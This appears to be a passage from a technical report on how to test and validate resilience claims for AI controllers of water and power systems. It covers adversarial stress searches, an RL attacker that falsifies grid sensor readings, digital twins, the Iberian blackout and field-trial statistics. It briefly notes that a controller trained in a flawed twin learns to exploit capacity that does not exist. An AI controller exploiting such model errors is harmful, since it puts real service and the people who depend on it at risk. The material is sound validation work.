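maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t ∈ E,

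where the s are states of the simulation, the a are disturbances, P is the probability of the whole sequence and E is the set of failures. A second AI program chooses a disturbance at each step. Through reinforcement learning, it finds out which disturbances lead to a failure without being too improbable. The simulator only has to reset, advance by one step and report whether the run has ended, so the engineer doesn't need to see inside the controller.

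In the tank example, this search should find the faulty sensor combined with a cut of just over 2.5 hours, because that combination is more likely than a five-hour cut. The company could then install a second sensor, but it would not learn the total failure probability, because five-hour cuts also contribute. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that searches of this kind tend to converge on a single failure. They can also find failures that are of little use to the engineer. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that the search often returned accidents that no driver could have avoided, and they changed the reward to discourage this.

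*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), which tested a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system, also describes a search for scenarios in which one system fails and another does not. This variant suits operators who are replacing an older controller. For the tank, it would skip power cuts in which both controllers fail and find those in which only the neural network lets the tank run low.

### A grid controller under random and deliberate faults

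Random tests and deliberate searches can give very different impressions of the same controller. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) tested a learned controller that relieves overloaded lines on a simulated 14-bus grid by changing how the lines connect. They averaged their results over 35 episodes of up to 28 days each (8,064 five-minute steps). They disturbed only the readings of generation, demand and line flow that the controller received, not the grid itself.

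In one set of tests, there was a 20% chance at each step that a reading would go missing or become wrong, for half an hour on average. The controller kept the grid running for about 95% as long as it did with correct readings. Tjhay and colleagues then trained an attacker by reinforcement learning to choose which readings to falsify and when. With this attacker, the grid survived for less than 30% as long. The attacker changed 53 of the controller's decisions per 1,000 steps, compared with 34 when a new random fault arrived at every step. This modest difference suggests that the attacker's timing and choice of readings caused much of the damage.

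The attacker could replace readings with zero or a very large number. A real control room's software might reject such readings, so the result may overstate the danger. The result also isn't a failure probability, because nobody knows how often such an attack would occur. With random faults, the total performance loss per 1,000 steps was 47 when the chance of a new fault was 20%, 146 at 40% and 55 at 60%. More faults should not make the controller perform better, so 35 episodes were probably too few to estimate this loss precisely.

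Recovery metrics can also mislead. The trained attacker looked the least harmful when measured by drops in performance per 1,000 steps, with 0.38 compared with 0.64 to 0.88 for random faults. This is probably because the grid failed too early for many separate drops to occur. An operator should therefore count any run that ends in a blackout as a failed recovery, whatever happened earlier in the run.

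Learned pump controllers have had milder tests. In *Gym4ReaL* (2025), one such controller outperformed simple rules, including some that switch pumps according to the tank level, on a simulated town water network. The benchmark's "resilience" score rewards meeting demand and avoiding overflow, so it would not show whether the network met a recovery deadline like the one in R.

### Hardware in the loop and fault injection

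Some problems appear only on real equipment. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real controller exchanges signals with a plant simulated in real time. In power hardware-in-the-loop, the simulator also drives real batteries or other equipment through amplifiers and feeds their response back into the simulation, according to the University of Texas' *HIL test*.

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, used real inverters to test an AI system that steadies grid voltage by coordinating solar inverters and batteries. In *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady*, engineer Rachid Darbali-Zamora explains that computer simulations had captured the grid's dynamics but not the communication problems. With real inverters connected, the team could see whether the controller still worked when messages arrived late or data links slowed. Sandia doesn't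 report how much delay the controller tolerated, a figure an operator would need for a resilience claim.

These tests are slow because real hardware can't run faster than real time. Running 18,445 six-hour recoveries of the tank on a single rig would take more than twelve years. A sensible plan is to search for failures in an ordinary simulator and repeat only the most informative ones on the hardware.

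Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose and recording the effect. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) describes how to do this for car electronics. Engineers record a fault-free "golden run", then repeat it with a fault, such as a speed sensor whose reading is off by a constant factor. A language model writes the test cases. For the tank, the company could replay the same day's demand twice, once normally and once with the level sensor stuck at 6 m. Since everything else is the same, any difference in the water level comes from the fault. The test shows how the controller responds to a stuck sensor, but not how often sensors stick.

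### Choosing the scenarios

Combinations of faults quickly become too numerous to test. A grid with 200 lines has 200 ways to lose one line, 19,900 ways to lose two and 1.3 million ways to lose three. Outages are not independent, because a storm can bring down several neighbouring lines within an hour. Multiplying the lines' separate outage probabilities would ignore this and make most combinations look negligible. The scenario distribution should therefore include the storm as an event that makes outages on all of the neighbouring lines more likely.

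Common test environments don't do this. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes the usual setup in Grid2Op, the simulator that Tjhay and colleagues also used. A program disconnects a random line from a fixed list, the line reconnects automatically, and a waiting period delays the next outage. This spaces the outages out, whereas a storm causes many close together. Even the frequency of single outages affects how controllers compare. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), when the grid lost up to two lines a day, controllers trained on several goals kept it running almost 40% longer than a controller trained on one. With up to four lines lost a day, the advantage was 24%.

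Attackers make the probabilities even harder to choose because they can wait for a bad moment. *Impact Assessment of Cyberattacks in Inverter-Based Microgrids* (2025) studies an attack that waits for a fault and then rapidly disconnects and reconnects the microgrid from the main grid. Multiplying the chance of a fault by the chance of an attack would badly underestimate the chance of both happening together. It makes more sense to assume the attack happens and claim only that service recovers from it.

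To simulate a cascade, in which one failure overloads other equipment and causes further failures, the engineer chooses only the initial fault and the simulator should produce the rest. This works only if the simulator includes the automatic switches that disconnect overloaded lines. Engineers should test communication losses of different lengths, since a controller may cope with missing data for ten seconds but not for ten minutes. Stormbreaker, a test environment for language models in power systems, offers "limit discovery", which makes a scenario harder until the AI fails, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026). Applied to lost communications, this method would find the longest interruption the controller can survive, which the operator can compare with past interruptions.

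### When the scenario distribution is wrong

More runs make an estimate more precise for the assumed disturbances but do nothing to correct them.

The tank shows how large the error can be. At two power cuts a year, ten years of records contain only 20 cuts. If these lasted 30 minutes on average, a standard 95% range for the true average is 20 to 49 minutes. With the tank at 5 m and maximum demand, as in the earlier example, the probability that the level falls below the floor is one in 2.8 million if the true average is 20 minutes and one in 450 if it is 49 minutes. Even if a simulation estimates this probability to within 10% for a 30-minute average, the result could be wrong by a factor of 50 or more in either direction.

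R's deadline is affected too. In the same example, the tank recovers in time only if the cut lasts two hours or less. The share of cuts longer than two hours is 0.3% if the average is 20 minutes and 8.7% if it is 49 minutes, so the records aren't enough to show whether the tank meets the 99% target under those conditions.

Even these figures assume that all power cuts follow one simple pattern. If one cut in 1,000 is a day-long outage caused by an ice storm, these outages alone make the tank run low about 20 times as often as the 30-minute average implies.

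The AI can also make the starting conditions wrong. The company's records of tank levels come from the old controller, but the new controller may keep the tank lower. At maximum demand, a tank that starts at 3 m instead of 5 m misses the deadline after any cut longer than 20 minutes. If cuts average 30 minutes, the failure rate rises from 1.8% to 51%. The company should therefore simulate ordinary weeks under the new controller and draw the starting levels from those.

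Reporting failure rates separately for each length of power cut and starting level also helps, because the company can then combine the same simulation results with new frequencies if better records of power cuts become available. With importance sampling, the company can similarly reuse existing runs by recalculating their weights. Neither method can account for a scenario that no run included, such as a flood that cuts the power and damages the pumps.

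## Testing whether a digital twin matches the real system

Before an operator can apply a simulated failure rate to a real grid or waterworks, someone must show that the simulator behaves like the real system under the disturbances the resilience claim covers. Many operators hope a digital twin will meet this requirement, because it continuously receives data from the real system.

### What makes a simulator a twin

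According to the US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), a digital twin mimics the structure and behaviour of a system, takes in data from it, makes predictions and informs decisions. Measurements from the system must change the model, and the model's predictions must change how people or machines run the system. A simulator of a typical water tank is therefore not a twin, and neither is a screen that displays the town tank's level but predicts nothing.

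The data update two things. The first is the current state. Suppose the twin predicts a level of 5.20 m with a typical error of 4 cm, while the sensor reads 5.10 m with a typical error of 2 cm. A common method, called data assimilation, moves the estimate towards the reading by an amount that depends on the two errors:

estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction), with K = 4² / (4² + 2²) = 0.8.

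The new estimate is 5.12 m, closer to the sensor because the sensor is more accurate.

The data also update the model's fixed numbers, such as the capacity of the pumps. With the pumps at full rate and the town drawing 200 m³ an hour, the level should rise by 0.80 m an hour. If it rises by only 0.70 m, the pumps may be worn and deliver 550 m³ an hour instead of 600. But a leak of 50 m³ an hour would produce the same readings. Turning the pumps off for an hour would distinguish the two causes, since only a leak would make the level fall faster than expected.

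Updating a digital twin makes it more accurate but complicates validation. A test in January applies to the model as it was then, and by June the software may have changed several of its parameters. The National Academies conclude that validation has to be continual because the real system, the model and the decisions based on the model all change. Experts also told them repeatedly that the publicity around digital twins exceeds the evidence of their success.

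### Comparing predictions with measurements

Engineers should first choose the quantities that the claim depends on. For the resilience claim R, these are the tank's lowest level after a power cut and the time until it is back at 5 m. The average error over a year is a poor substitute because, with two cuts a year and six hours of recovery after each, only 12 of 8,760 hours matter for R. A twin that is wrong by 2 cm in ordinary hours and by 1 m in those 12 has an average error of only 2.1 cm.

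Next, testers run matched scenarios. They take a recorded power cut, give the twin the same starting level, demand, cut length and pump commands, and compare its predictions with what happened. They have to switch off data assimilation for this test, because otherwise the twin receives a new level reading every few minutes and appears to predict a recovery that it is largely copying from those readings.

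The third task is to measure the discrepancy and work out how much of it the model is responsible for. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) sets out a method in its V&V 20 standard for simulations of fluid flow and heat transfer. If S is the simulated value and D the measured one, the comparison error is

E = S − D,

and its uncertainty is

u = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²).

The three terms are the uncertainties from the numerical solution, the inputs and the measurement. Suppose the twin predicts a recovery in 5.6 hours and the real tank takes 5.9, so E is −0.3 hours. If the three uncertainties are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.10 hours, u is 0.19 hours. Allowing twice u in each direction, the model's own error lies between about −0.67 and +0.07 hours. A real recovery could take 40 minutes longer than the twin predicts, which calling the twin "validated" would not show. Until it has better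 data, the company should count a simulated recovery as a success only if it takes less than 5 hours 20 minutes.

Finally, engineers need to test the model on data they didn't use to adjust it. If they tune the pump capacity until the twin reproduces a particular power cut, the match is weak evidence that the twin will predict the next one. They should divide the records by event, because successive five-minute readings from one cut are so similar that a twin fitted to half of them will almost certainly match the other half. The town has only 20 cuts on record, so keeping some for testing leaves fewer for adjusting the model.

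### Disturbances missing from the data

A twin can match years of normal operation and still be wrong about recovery, because some parts of the plant only matter after a disturbance. In an ordinary week, nobody restarts all the tank's pumps from a standstill. Suppose a protective relay holds them off for 30 minutes after the power returns. A two-hour cut at maximum demand then takes the tank from 5 m to 3.0 m, and recovery takes seven and a half hours. Without the delay, the level would fall only to 3.4 m and recovery would take six hours. Data from normal operation would never reveal the delay, so the twin's automatic updates couldn't correct for it.

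Engineers who use a model outside the range in which it was tested may not know which way it will err. While the space shuttle Columbia was in orbit in 2003, engineers used a model to estimate the damage from a piece of foam hundreds of times larger than any debris in the model's test data. The model predicted serious damage. The engineers discounted the result, partly because the model had overestimated the damage from small debris, and the shuttle broke up on re-entry. The National Academies still list validation under such "extrapolatory conditions" as a research need. They consider validation methods least mature for models learned from data and for systems with many interacting parts, and a digital twin of a power grid usually involves both.

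If a learned controller keeps the tank lower than the old controller did, the records don't show whether the twin is accurate at those levels. Training the controller in the twin can make this worse, because if the twin overstates the pumps' capacity at low levels, training will reward the controller for using capacity that doesn't exist.

Where nobody can measure the surroundings in advance, developers can widen the range of the twin's predictions. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables through currents that its developers can only partly model. They include the uncertainty in reachable sets that the software computes during the mission. For the tank, the company could similarly assume a restart delay of zero to 30 minutes until a test narrows the range.

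### What the credibility standards demand

NASA responded to the Columbia accident with a standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, first issued in 2008. Engineers use it to rate several aspects of a simulation from 0 to 4, including validation, the quality of the input data and the uncertainty of the results. For validation, a low rating means the model agrees with simple reference cases, while the highest requires agreement with data from the real system in its real setting. The tank's twin might get a 4 for ordinary operation and a 1 for restarting the pumps, in which case a single rating for the whole twin would mislead decision-makers.

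ASME's V&V 40 standard, which covers medical devices, ties the amount of validation a model needs to how much a decision depends on the model and how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be. A company that uses a digital twin to schedule maintenance needs less validation than one that uses it as the main support for a claimed 99% recovery rate. If a field trial supports the same claim, the decision depends less on the twin, so the twin may need less validation.

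The United Nations guidelines for automated vehicles let manufacturers use virtual tests as part of their safety evidence. A manufacturer has to describe the whole chain of simulation tools, state the limits within which the chain is valid, and compare its results with physical tests. The guidelines also cover how the manufacturer manages changes to the tools and whether its staff are competent to use them.

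None of these frameworks sets a universal pass mark for accuracy, and it is hard to see how one could. An error of 20 minutes in the recovery time doesn't matter if the tank usually recovers in three hours, but it invalidates the claim if recovery usually takes five hours and 50 minutes.

### Solar plants in California and Texas

The best evidence that infrastructure models can pass routine checks but fail in a disturbance comes from solar power. Solar panels produce direct current, which inverters convert for the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's power grids, investigated several events in which a brief short circuit made many inverters cut their output at once.

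| Disturbance | Solar output lost | Two largest causes |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Cut Fire, California, August 2016 | almost 1,200 MW | miscalculated frequency (about 700 MW); pause at low voltage (about 450 MW) |
| Odessa, Texas, May 2021 | 1,112 MW | loss of synchronism with the grid's wave (389 MW); overvoltage at the inverter (269 MW) |
| Odessa, Texas, June 2022 | 1,711 MW | overcurrent at the inverter (459 MW); protection against powering an isolated part of the grid (385 MW) |

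The Blue Cut wildfire caused short circuits on transmission lines. These briefly distorted the voltage wave, and some inverters miscalculated the grid's frequency as below 57 Hz, the level at which they were set to trip immediately. The frequency never fell below about 59.87 Hz. The manufacturer responded by adding a delay before the trip.

Both Odessa events began with a short circuit at a conventional power station. The 2022 event involved many of the solar plants that had cut their output a year earlier. It also removed 844 MW of conventional generation, bringing the total loss to 2,555 MW.

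The models that plant owners had submitted to the grid operators did not show these trips. Planners usually simulate a large grid with models that average the voltage and current over each cycle, which lasts a sixtieth of a second. Much of the protection that tripped the inverters acts within a fraction of a cycle, so these models can't reproduce it. More detailed models can, but only if they contain the settings engineers installed at the plant. Routine tests of a plant's model had also used only small changes in voltage or output, which don't trigger the protection.

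NERC first issued alerts and voluntary guidelines. In October 2023, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write mandatory standards on data sharing, model validation, planning studies and performance during disturbances. In 2025, the commission approved the first of these standards, which require inverter-based plants to stay connected through specified disturbances and to install equipment that records what happens when they don't. Engineers need these recordings to validate a model against the event.

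### The Iberian blackout

Missing records limited the investigation of a much larger event, the collapse of the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal within about 90 seconds on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, convened a 49-member expert panel, which published its final report in March 2026.

The main problem was rising voltage. Operators control voltage largely through reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. A plant that absorbs reactive power holds the voltage down. In Spain, most renewable plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) works through the effect with a typical ratio. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW in the minute before the first big trip. At that ratio,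 they also absorbed about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) less reactive power, which pushed the voltage up.

A transformer near Granada then tripped and disconnected 355 MW of generation that had been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power, which raised the voltage further. Another 727 MW of generation tripped near Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed by 928 MW across several provinces, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Automatic load shedding, which protects the grid when it is short of generation, started as designed. But customers' equipment had also been absorbing reactive power, so disconnecting it made the voltage rise again.

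The Granada trip shows why the choice of quantity matters. According to Albustami and Taha, the voltage on the 400 kV transmission grid just before the trip was 417.9 kV, which is within even the stricter 420 kV limit used in most of Europe. But the relay measured the voltage on the other side of the transformer, so a simulation that checked only the transmission voltage would have counted this plant as safe. A model based on the official rules would have been wrong about other plants too, since the panel found that many protection settings diverged from the requirements. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, some plants tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief voltage spike to pass.

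The panel's simulations of the collapse indicated that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade. More inertia, meaning more heavy spinning machines that resist changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that this holds "even with significantly higher inertia values". This result is useful because early public debate about the blackout had focused on inertia.

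These answers depend on how well the simulated grid matches the real one, and Power Magazine gives no figure for the agreement. The panel acknowledged large gaps in the data. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April'* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not identify why some units tripped, because the owners said they had no fault records. Some clocks were not synchronised well enough to put events in order, and the panel had to estimate some of the losses. pv magazine reports that distribution companies also had no actual production data for generators below 1 MW, most of which are on rooftops. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) likewise attributes the many unexplained trips to poor monitoring of small generators.

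In the minute before the Granada trip, 208 MW of small wind and solar plants reduced their output or disconnected for unknown reasons. The net load on local grids also rose by about 317 MW, which the panel could only partly attribute to rooftop solar. Together these changes equal about a quarter of the 2,010 MW lost in the three large trips that followed, which is too much to ignore. An engineer could make a simulation match the recorded voltages by assuming various mixtures of lost solar power and extra demand, and each mixture would give a different prediction for the next event. The finding on inertia is less affected by this problem because it held across a wide range of values. A precise figure for how much reactive power would have been enough deserves more caution.

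The panel recommends that operators save a common model of the European grid immediately after any major event, so that later simulations start from the same state. It also recommends checking every unexpected trip in normal operation. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the event as the first in continental Europe in which plants disconnected in a cascade while voltages rose, so no earlier blackout could have served as a test case. However, EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) reports that overvoltage protection had often disconnected generators and customers in Spain before. Each of those trips was a chance to compare a plant's real settings with its model. The energy companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the EPRI review and have an interest in who is blamed, but the panel's recommendation to check unexpected trips also supports making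 these comparisons.

Live data might not have helped. According to EPRI, operators manually switched equipment more than a hundred times that morning, mostly lines and the reactors that absorb reactive power. Control-room tools typically repeat their analysis every five or ten minutes, so an operator can change the grid several times before the next result. A twin that refreshed every five minutes would have missed the entire cascade, from the first large trip to the collapse.

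Albustami and Taha propose a method that would fill part of this gap. For each possible event, it computes the voltage at every overvoltage relay and predicts which plants would trip next. Where a relay's settings or measurements are missing, it uses bounds. If the bounds don't support a conclusion, it reports that the data are insufficient, much as a verifier returns "unknown". On a simulated grid with 2,000 buses, the method flagged every event that caused a further trip within the relays' reaction time, and no plant it classified as safe tripped. But they tested it against a slower, more detailed simulation that reproduces the mechanism of the blackout, not against measurements from Spain. Whether either the method or the simulation matches the real grid depends on relay settings, which in April 2025 often differed from what the rules required.

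AI caused none of these events. The inverters and relays followed fixed settings, and the operators in Spain switched lines and reactors by hand. The events still matter because developers train and test AI grid controllers on the same kinds of model. If the model leaves out the relay near Granada, a controller can learn to reconnect lines whenever the grid oscillates, as the Spanish operators did, and never encounter the rise in voltage that disconnects a plant. Bialek adds that software increasingly determines how a grid behaves as inverters replace spinning machines, and that "physics never fails but software can". Models will therefore depend more and more on settings that someone can change without touching the equipment.

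Recovery is even harder to model than collapse. Restoring power took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. According to Power Magazine, attempts to restart the grid from local power stations failed in several regions. Voice communications broke down, some stations had trouble starting without outside power, and solar plants that nobody could control destabilized small restored areas. A twin that supports a claim about recovery time would have to include all of these problems.

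### How well simulation predicts a learned controller

Robotics has better data on this question because researchers can run the same controller many times in a simulator and on a real machine. Kaifeng Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with digital twins of soft objects, which are difficult to simulate. They built the twins from videos of real objects, then tested learned controllers on tasks such as packing a plush toy and routing a rope. Success rates in simulation and reality had a correlation above 0.9, where 1 means that plotting one against the other gives a straight rising line.

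This is strong evidence that such a twin can rank controllers, but a high correlation doesn't mean that the simulated and real success rates are equal. Suppose three controllers succeed in 95%, 85% and 75% of real attempts, and in 99%, 98% and 97% of simulated ones. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the twin overstates the third controller's success rate by 22 percentage points. A water company could rely on a twin like this to choose between two pump controllers. To support the 99% in claim R, it would also need to know the difference between the simulated and real rates during power cuts.

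The robot tasks are also easier to validate than a grid or a waterworks. A researcher can put the toy back on the table and try again within a minute, and a failed attempt does no harm, whereas no one would deliberately repeat Spain's blackout to check a model.

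## What field trials can and cannot show

Field trials don't depend on a model, but they include few disturbances. Before the water company relies on a trial as evidence for claim R, it should work out how many successful recoveries it would need to see.

### How many successes are enough

Let p be the probability that the tank misses R's floor or deadline after a power cut. If the outcomes of different cuts are independent, the probability that n cuts in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company picks a small probability α, usually 0.05. It then asks how long a run of successes has to be before a controller with failure probability p would have only that small a chance of producing it:

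(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p).

For R, p is 0.01 and n comes to 298.1, so the company needs 299 successes and no failures to have 95% confidence in a success rate of at least 99%. Here, 95% confidence means that a controller with a lower success rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. The probability that the controller meets R also depends on what the company knew beforehand, for instance from a proof, so it need not be 95%.

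| Claimed success rate | Successes needed, with no failure | Years at two power cuts a year | Years at one power cut every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 15 | 58 |
| 99% | 299 | 150 | 598 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 1,498 | 5,990 |

The town has two power cuts a year, so a field trial of its tank would need to run for 150 years. A one-year trial with two successes supports a claimed success rate of only 22%, and a ten-year trial with 20 successes supports 86%. Several towns with the same tank and controller could pool their results. If each town has one cut every two years, they would need 598 site-years in total, which 100 towns would accumulate in about six years.

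A good controller can also fail the test. One with a true success rate of 99.5%, which is better than R requires, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cuts without a failure. After one failure, the company needs 473 cuts in total to make the same claim. It should decide before the trial how many failures it will allow, because otherwise it could keep testing until the results supported the claim.

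### Very rare failures

When p is small, the rule simplifies to n ≈ 3/p for 95% confidence, so a requirement ten times stricter needs ten times as many trials. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the rule to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that a self-driving car does at least as well would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 400 years and 8.8 billion miles, because around 96 deaths would have to occur. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles could be enough to support a claim about injury rates.

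Aircraft software has to meet even stricter requirements. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, a tester would wait more than a million years to see one copy fail, or 114 years to see the first failure among 10,000 copies. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) likewise argues that engineers often can't demonstrate that a system meets such requirements, even when it might. A requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour prompted that paper, according to *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011). IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises this difficulty,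 according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

Claim R is about ten million times less strict than Butler and Finelli's requirement, but testing a single tank still can't demonstrate it within a human lifetime because power cuts are rare. The aircraft software makes decisions many times a second, so its requirement is hard to demonstrate because the permitted failure probability is tiny.

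### When the count is misleading

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and take place under the conditions the claim covers. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, accepts the conclusion about self-driving cars but points out that the argument assumes that neither the system nor its pattern of use changes.

Pooling results from several towns can break the independence assumption. Suppose 299 power cuts come from 60 storms, each cutting power in about five towns. If the towns in a storm nearly always recover or fail together, the company has seen only about 60 independent events. With no failures, 60 events support a success rate of 95%, rather than the 99% that 299 independent events would support.

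Conditions during the trial may also be too easy. Suppose the company staged 280 of the 299 cuts as 30-minute outages on quiet nights, and only 19 occurred naturally. A run of 19 successes supports a success rate of 85% for natural cuts. The staged cuts add little to this, because almost any controller would recover from a short outage at low demand.

### From shadow mode to full control

An operator can reduce the risk of a trial by handing over control in stages. Each stage leaves something untested, as the tank shows.

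| Stage | What the neural network does | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | computes pump rates, which the software records but doesn't carry out | how the network copes with tank levels that its own decisions would cause |
| Advice | recommends pump rates to staff, who decide | what happens when staff don't correct a mistake |
| Bounded authority | runs the pumps between 5 and 8 m; a fallback controller takes over outside this range | how the network behaves when the tank is low, including most of a recovery |
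| Wider authority | runs the pumps at every level | disturbances that have yet to occur |

In shadow mode, the AI's actions never affect the plant. Suppose the tank is at 6 m at 8 p.m. and the network would stop the pumps until electricity gets cheaper at midnight. The old controller keeps pumping and holds the level at 6 m. If the town draws 300 m³ an hour, stopping the pumps would have lowered the level to 3.6 m by midnight. The network never receives that level as input, so the records can't show how it would respond to a power failure at that point. Shadow mode is still an easy way to find crude errors, such as a command to keep pumping at 9 m.

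When the AI only gives advice, a trial measures the AI and the staff together. Staff who reject bad advice make the AI look better than it is, so the company should record every rejection. Test drivers have the same effect when they intervene in self-driving cars. According to Kalra and Paddock, developers can analyse each intervention to work out whether the car would have crashed without it. But that analysis depends on a model, so part of the result no longer comes from the field.

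Under bounded authority, the network controls the plant directly, but the fallback controller hides some of the network's mistakes. If the company plans to keep the fallback permanently, it should test the two together. If it plans to remove the fallback later, it should count every takeover by the fallback as a failure of the network, even when the tank stays safe.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, follows similar steps. It first drives a new vehicle autonomously with a specialist on board. When it removes the human driver in a new city, it carries only employees before opening the service to the public. In July 2026 it was preparing for employee-only service in four more cities. It had also begun driving a new model, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, with a specialist on board, although it was already carrying the public without drivers in more than ten cities.

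### Staged outages and recovery drills

The water company can stage outages by opening a breaker instead of waiting for the power to fail. At one a week, it would take about seven months to reach the 29 outages needed for a 90% claim and just under six years to reach the 299 needed for a 99% claim.

To make these outages representative, the company should draw their times and lengths at random from its records instead of choosing convenient ones. Staff shouldn't top up the tank beforehand, because the test also has to measure how full the network leaves it. The company also needs a rule for ending a dangerous test. It could restore the power whenever the level reaches 2 m, which at peak demand leaves an hour and a quarter before the level falls to 1 m. It should count any test it ends early as a failure, because leaving those tests out would remove the longest and most demanding outages from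 the results.

A few drills can't establish a 99% success rate, but the first would reveal any fault that occurs every time, such as the protective relay that delays the pumps' restart. The rule for counting successes also gives the number of drills needed to find a less frequent fault. If a pump fails to restart after one power cut in ten, 29 drills have a 95% chance of showing the fault at least once. For the same chance of finding a fault that appears after one cut in 100, the company would need 299 drills.

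A recovery drill should also include the people involved. Someone has to notice the alarm, reach the site, restart any equipment that doesn't restart itself, and decide when to return control to the network. These steps can take longer than refilling the tank.

Opening a breaker at the pumping station leaves the rest of the town with power. In a regional blackout, the phone network may also fail, traffic may block the roads and the repair crew may be busy elsewhere. After the Iberian blackout, voice communications broke down while operators were trying to restart the grid. The company can imitate some of these conditions by disconnecting the site's data link and forbidding staff to use mobile phones during the drill.

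### What infrastructure operators have published

A trial report should state how long the AI ran, how much authority it had, what the operator compared it with and what happened during disturbances. The published accounts of AI at the Fadhili gas plant and at K-water's treatment plants include no figures for disturbances, and NESO's availability figure for its solar forecasts doesn't measure how well they performed during disturbances.

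Most research on learned grid controllers has been done in simulation. The survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Power Grids* (2024) describes reinforcement learning methods for local grids as proofs of concept that are still far from practical deployment. *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024) tests a voltage controller on 10,000 scenarios for a 200-bus grid. With no reward for leaving transformers unchanged, the controller adjusted all 17 of them in 2,605 scenarios. Increasing that reward reduced the number of adjustments. A field trial could measure how much wear those adjustments cause.

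Operators may have run better trials without publishing them, but a buyer can't learn from these accounts how often an AI-controlled plant recovers.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

The largest field record of an AI system that controls physical equipment comes from driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

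| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or suffers a serious injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Someone reports an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The human figures come from police reports and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It raises the human rate for all injury crashes because about 32% of them are never reported to the police, but it doesn't adjust the rates for the other two types. It also counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. When two human drivers hit each other, that is one crash but two vehicles, so comparing Waymo's vehicle count with a human crash count would make Waymo look almost twice as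 bad as it is.

The difference is much too large to be due to chance. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a death or serious injury, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. With three observed crashes, the standard 95% range for the expected number extends to about nine, well below 58. The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer front-to-rear collisions.

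Waymo made the comparison itself, although the methods have passed peer review and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculations. It acknowledges that the benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day and that none of the five cities gets much snow. The human average also includes drunk drivers and older cars, so an attentive driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, and that catastrophic crashes are rare. The table doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries, and 271 million miles is slightly less than Kalra and Paddock's minimum for a claim about deaths.

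These points limit how far the result extends, but they don't seriously weaken it as evidence about crashes on ordinary days in these five places.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first send a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then wait for the answer.

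According to the account that Waymo (2026) filed with the state regulator, the first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable problems until about 5 p.m. The cars then sent far more requests than usual, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day in most of the city.

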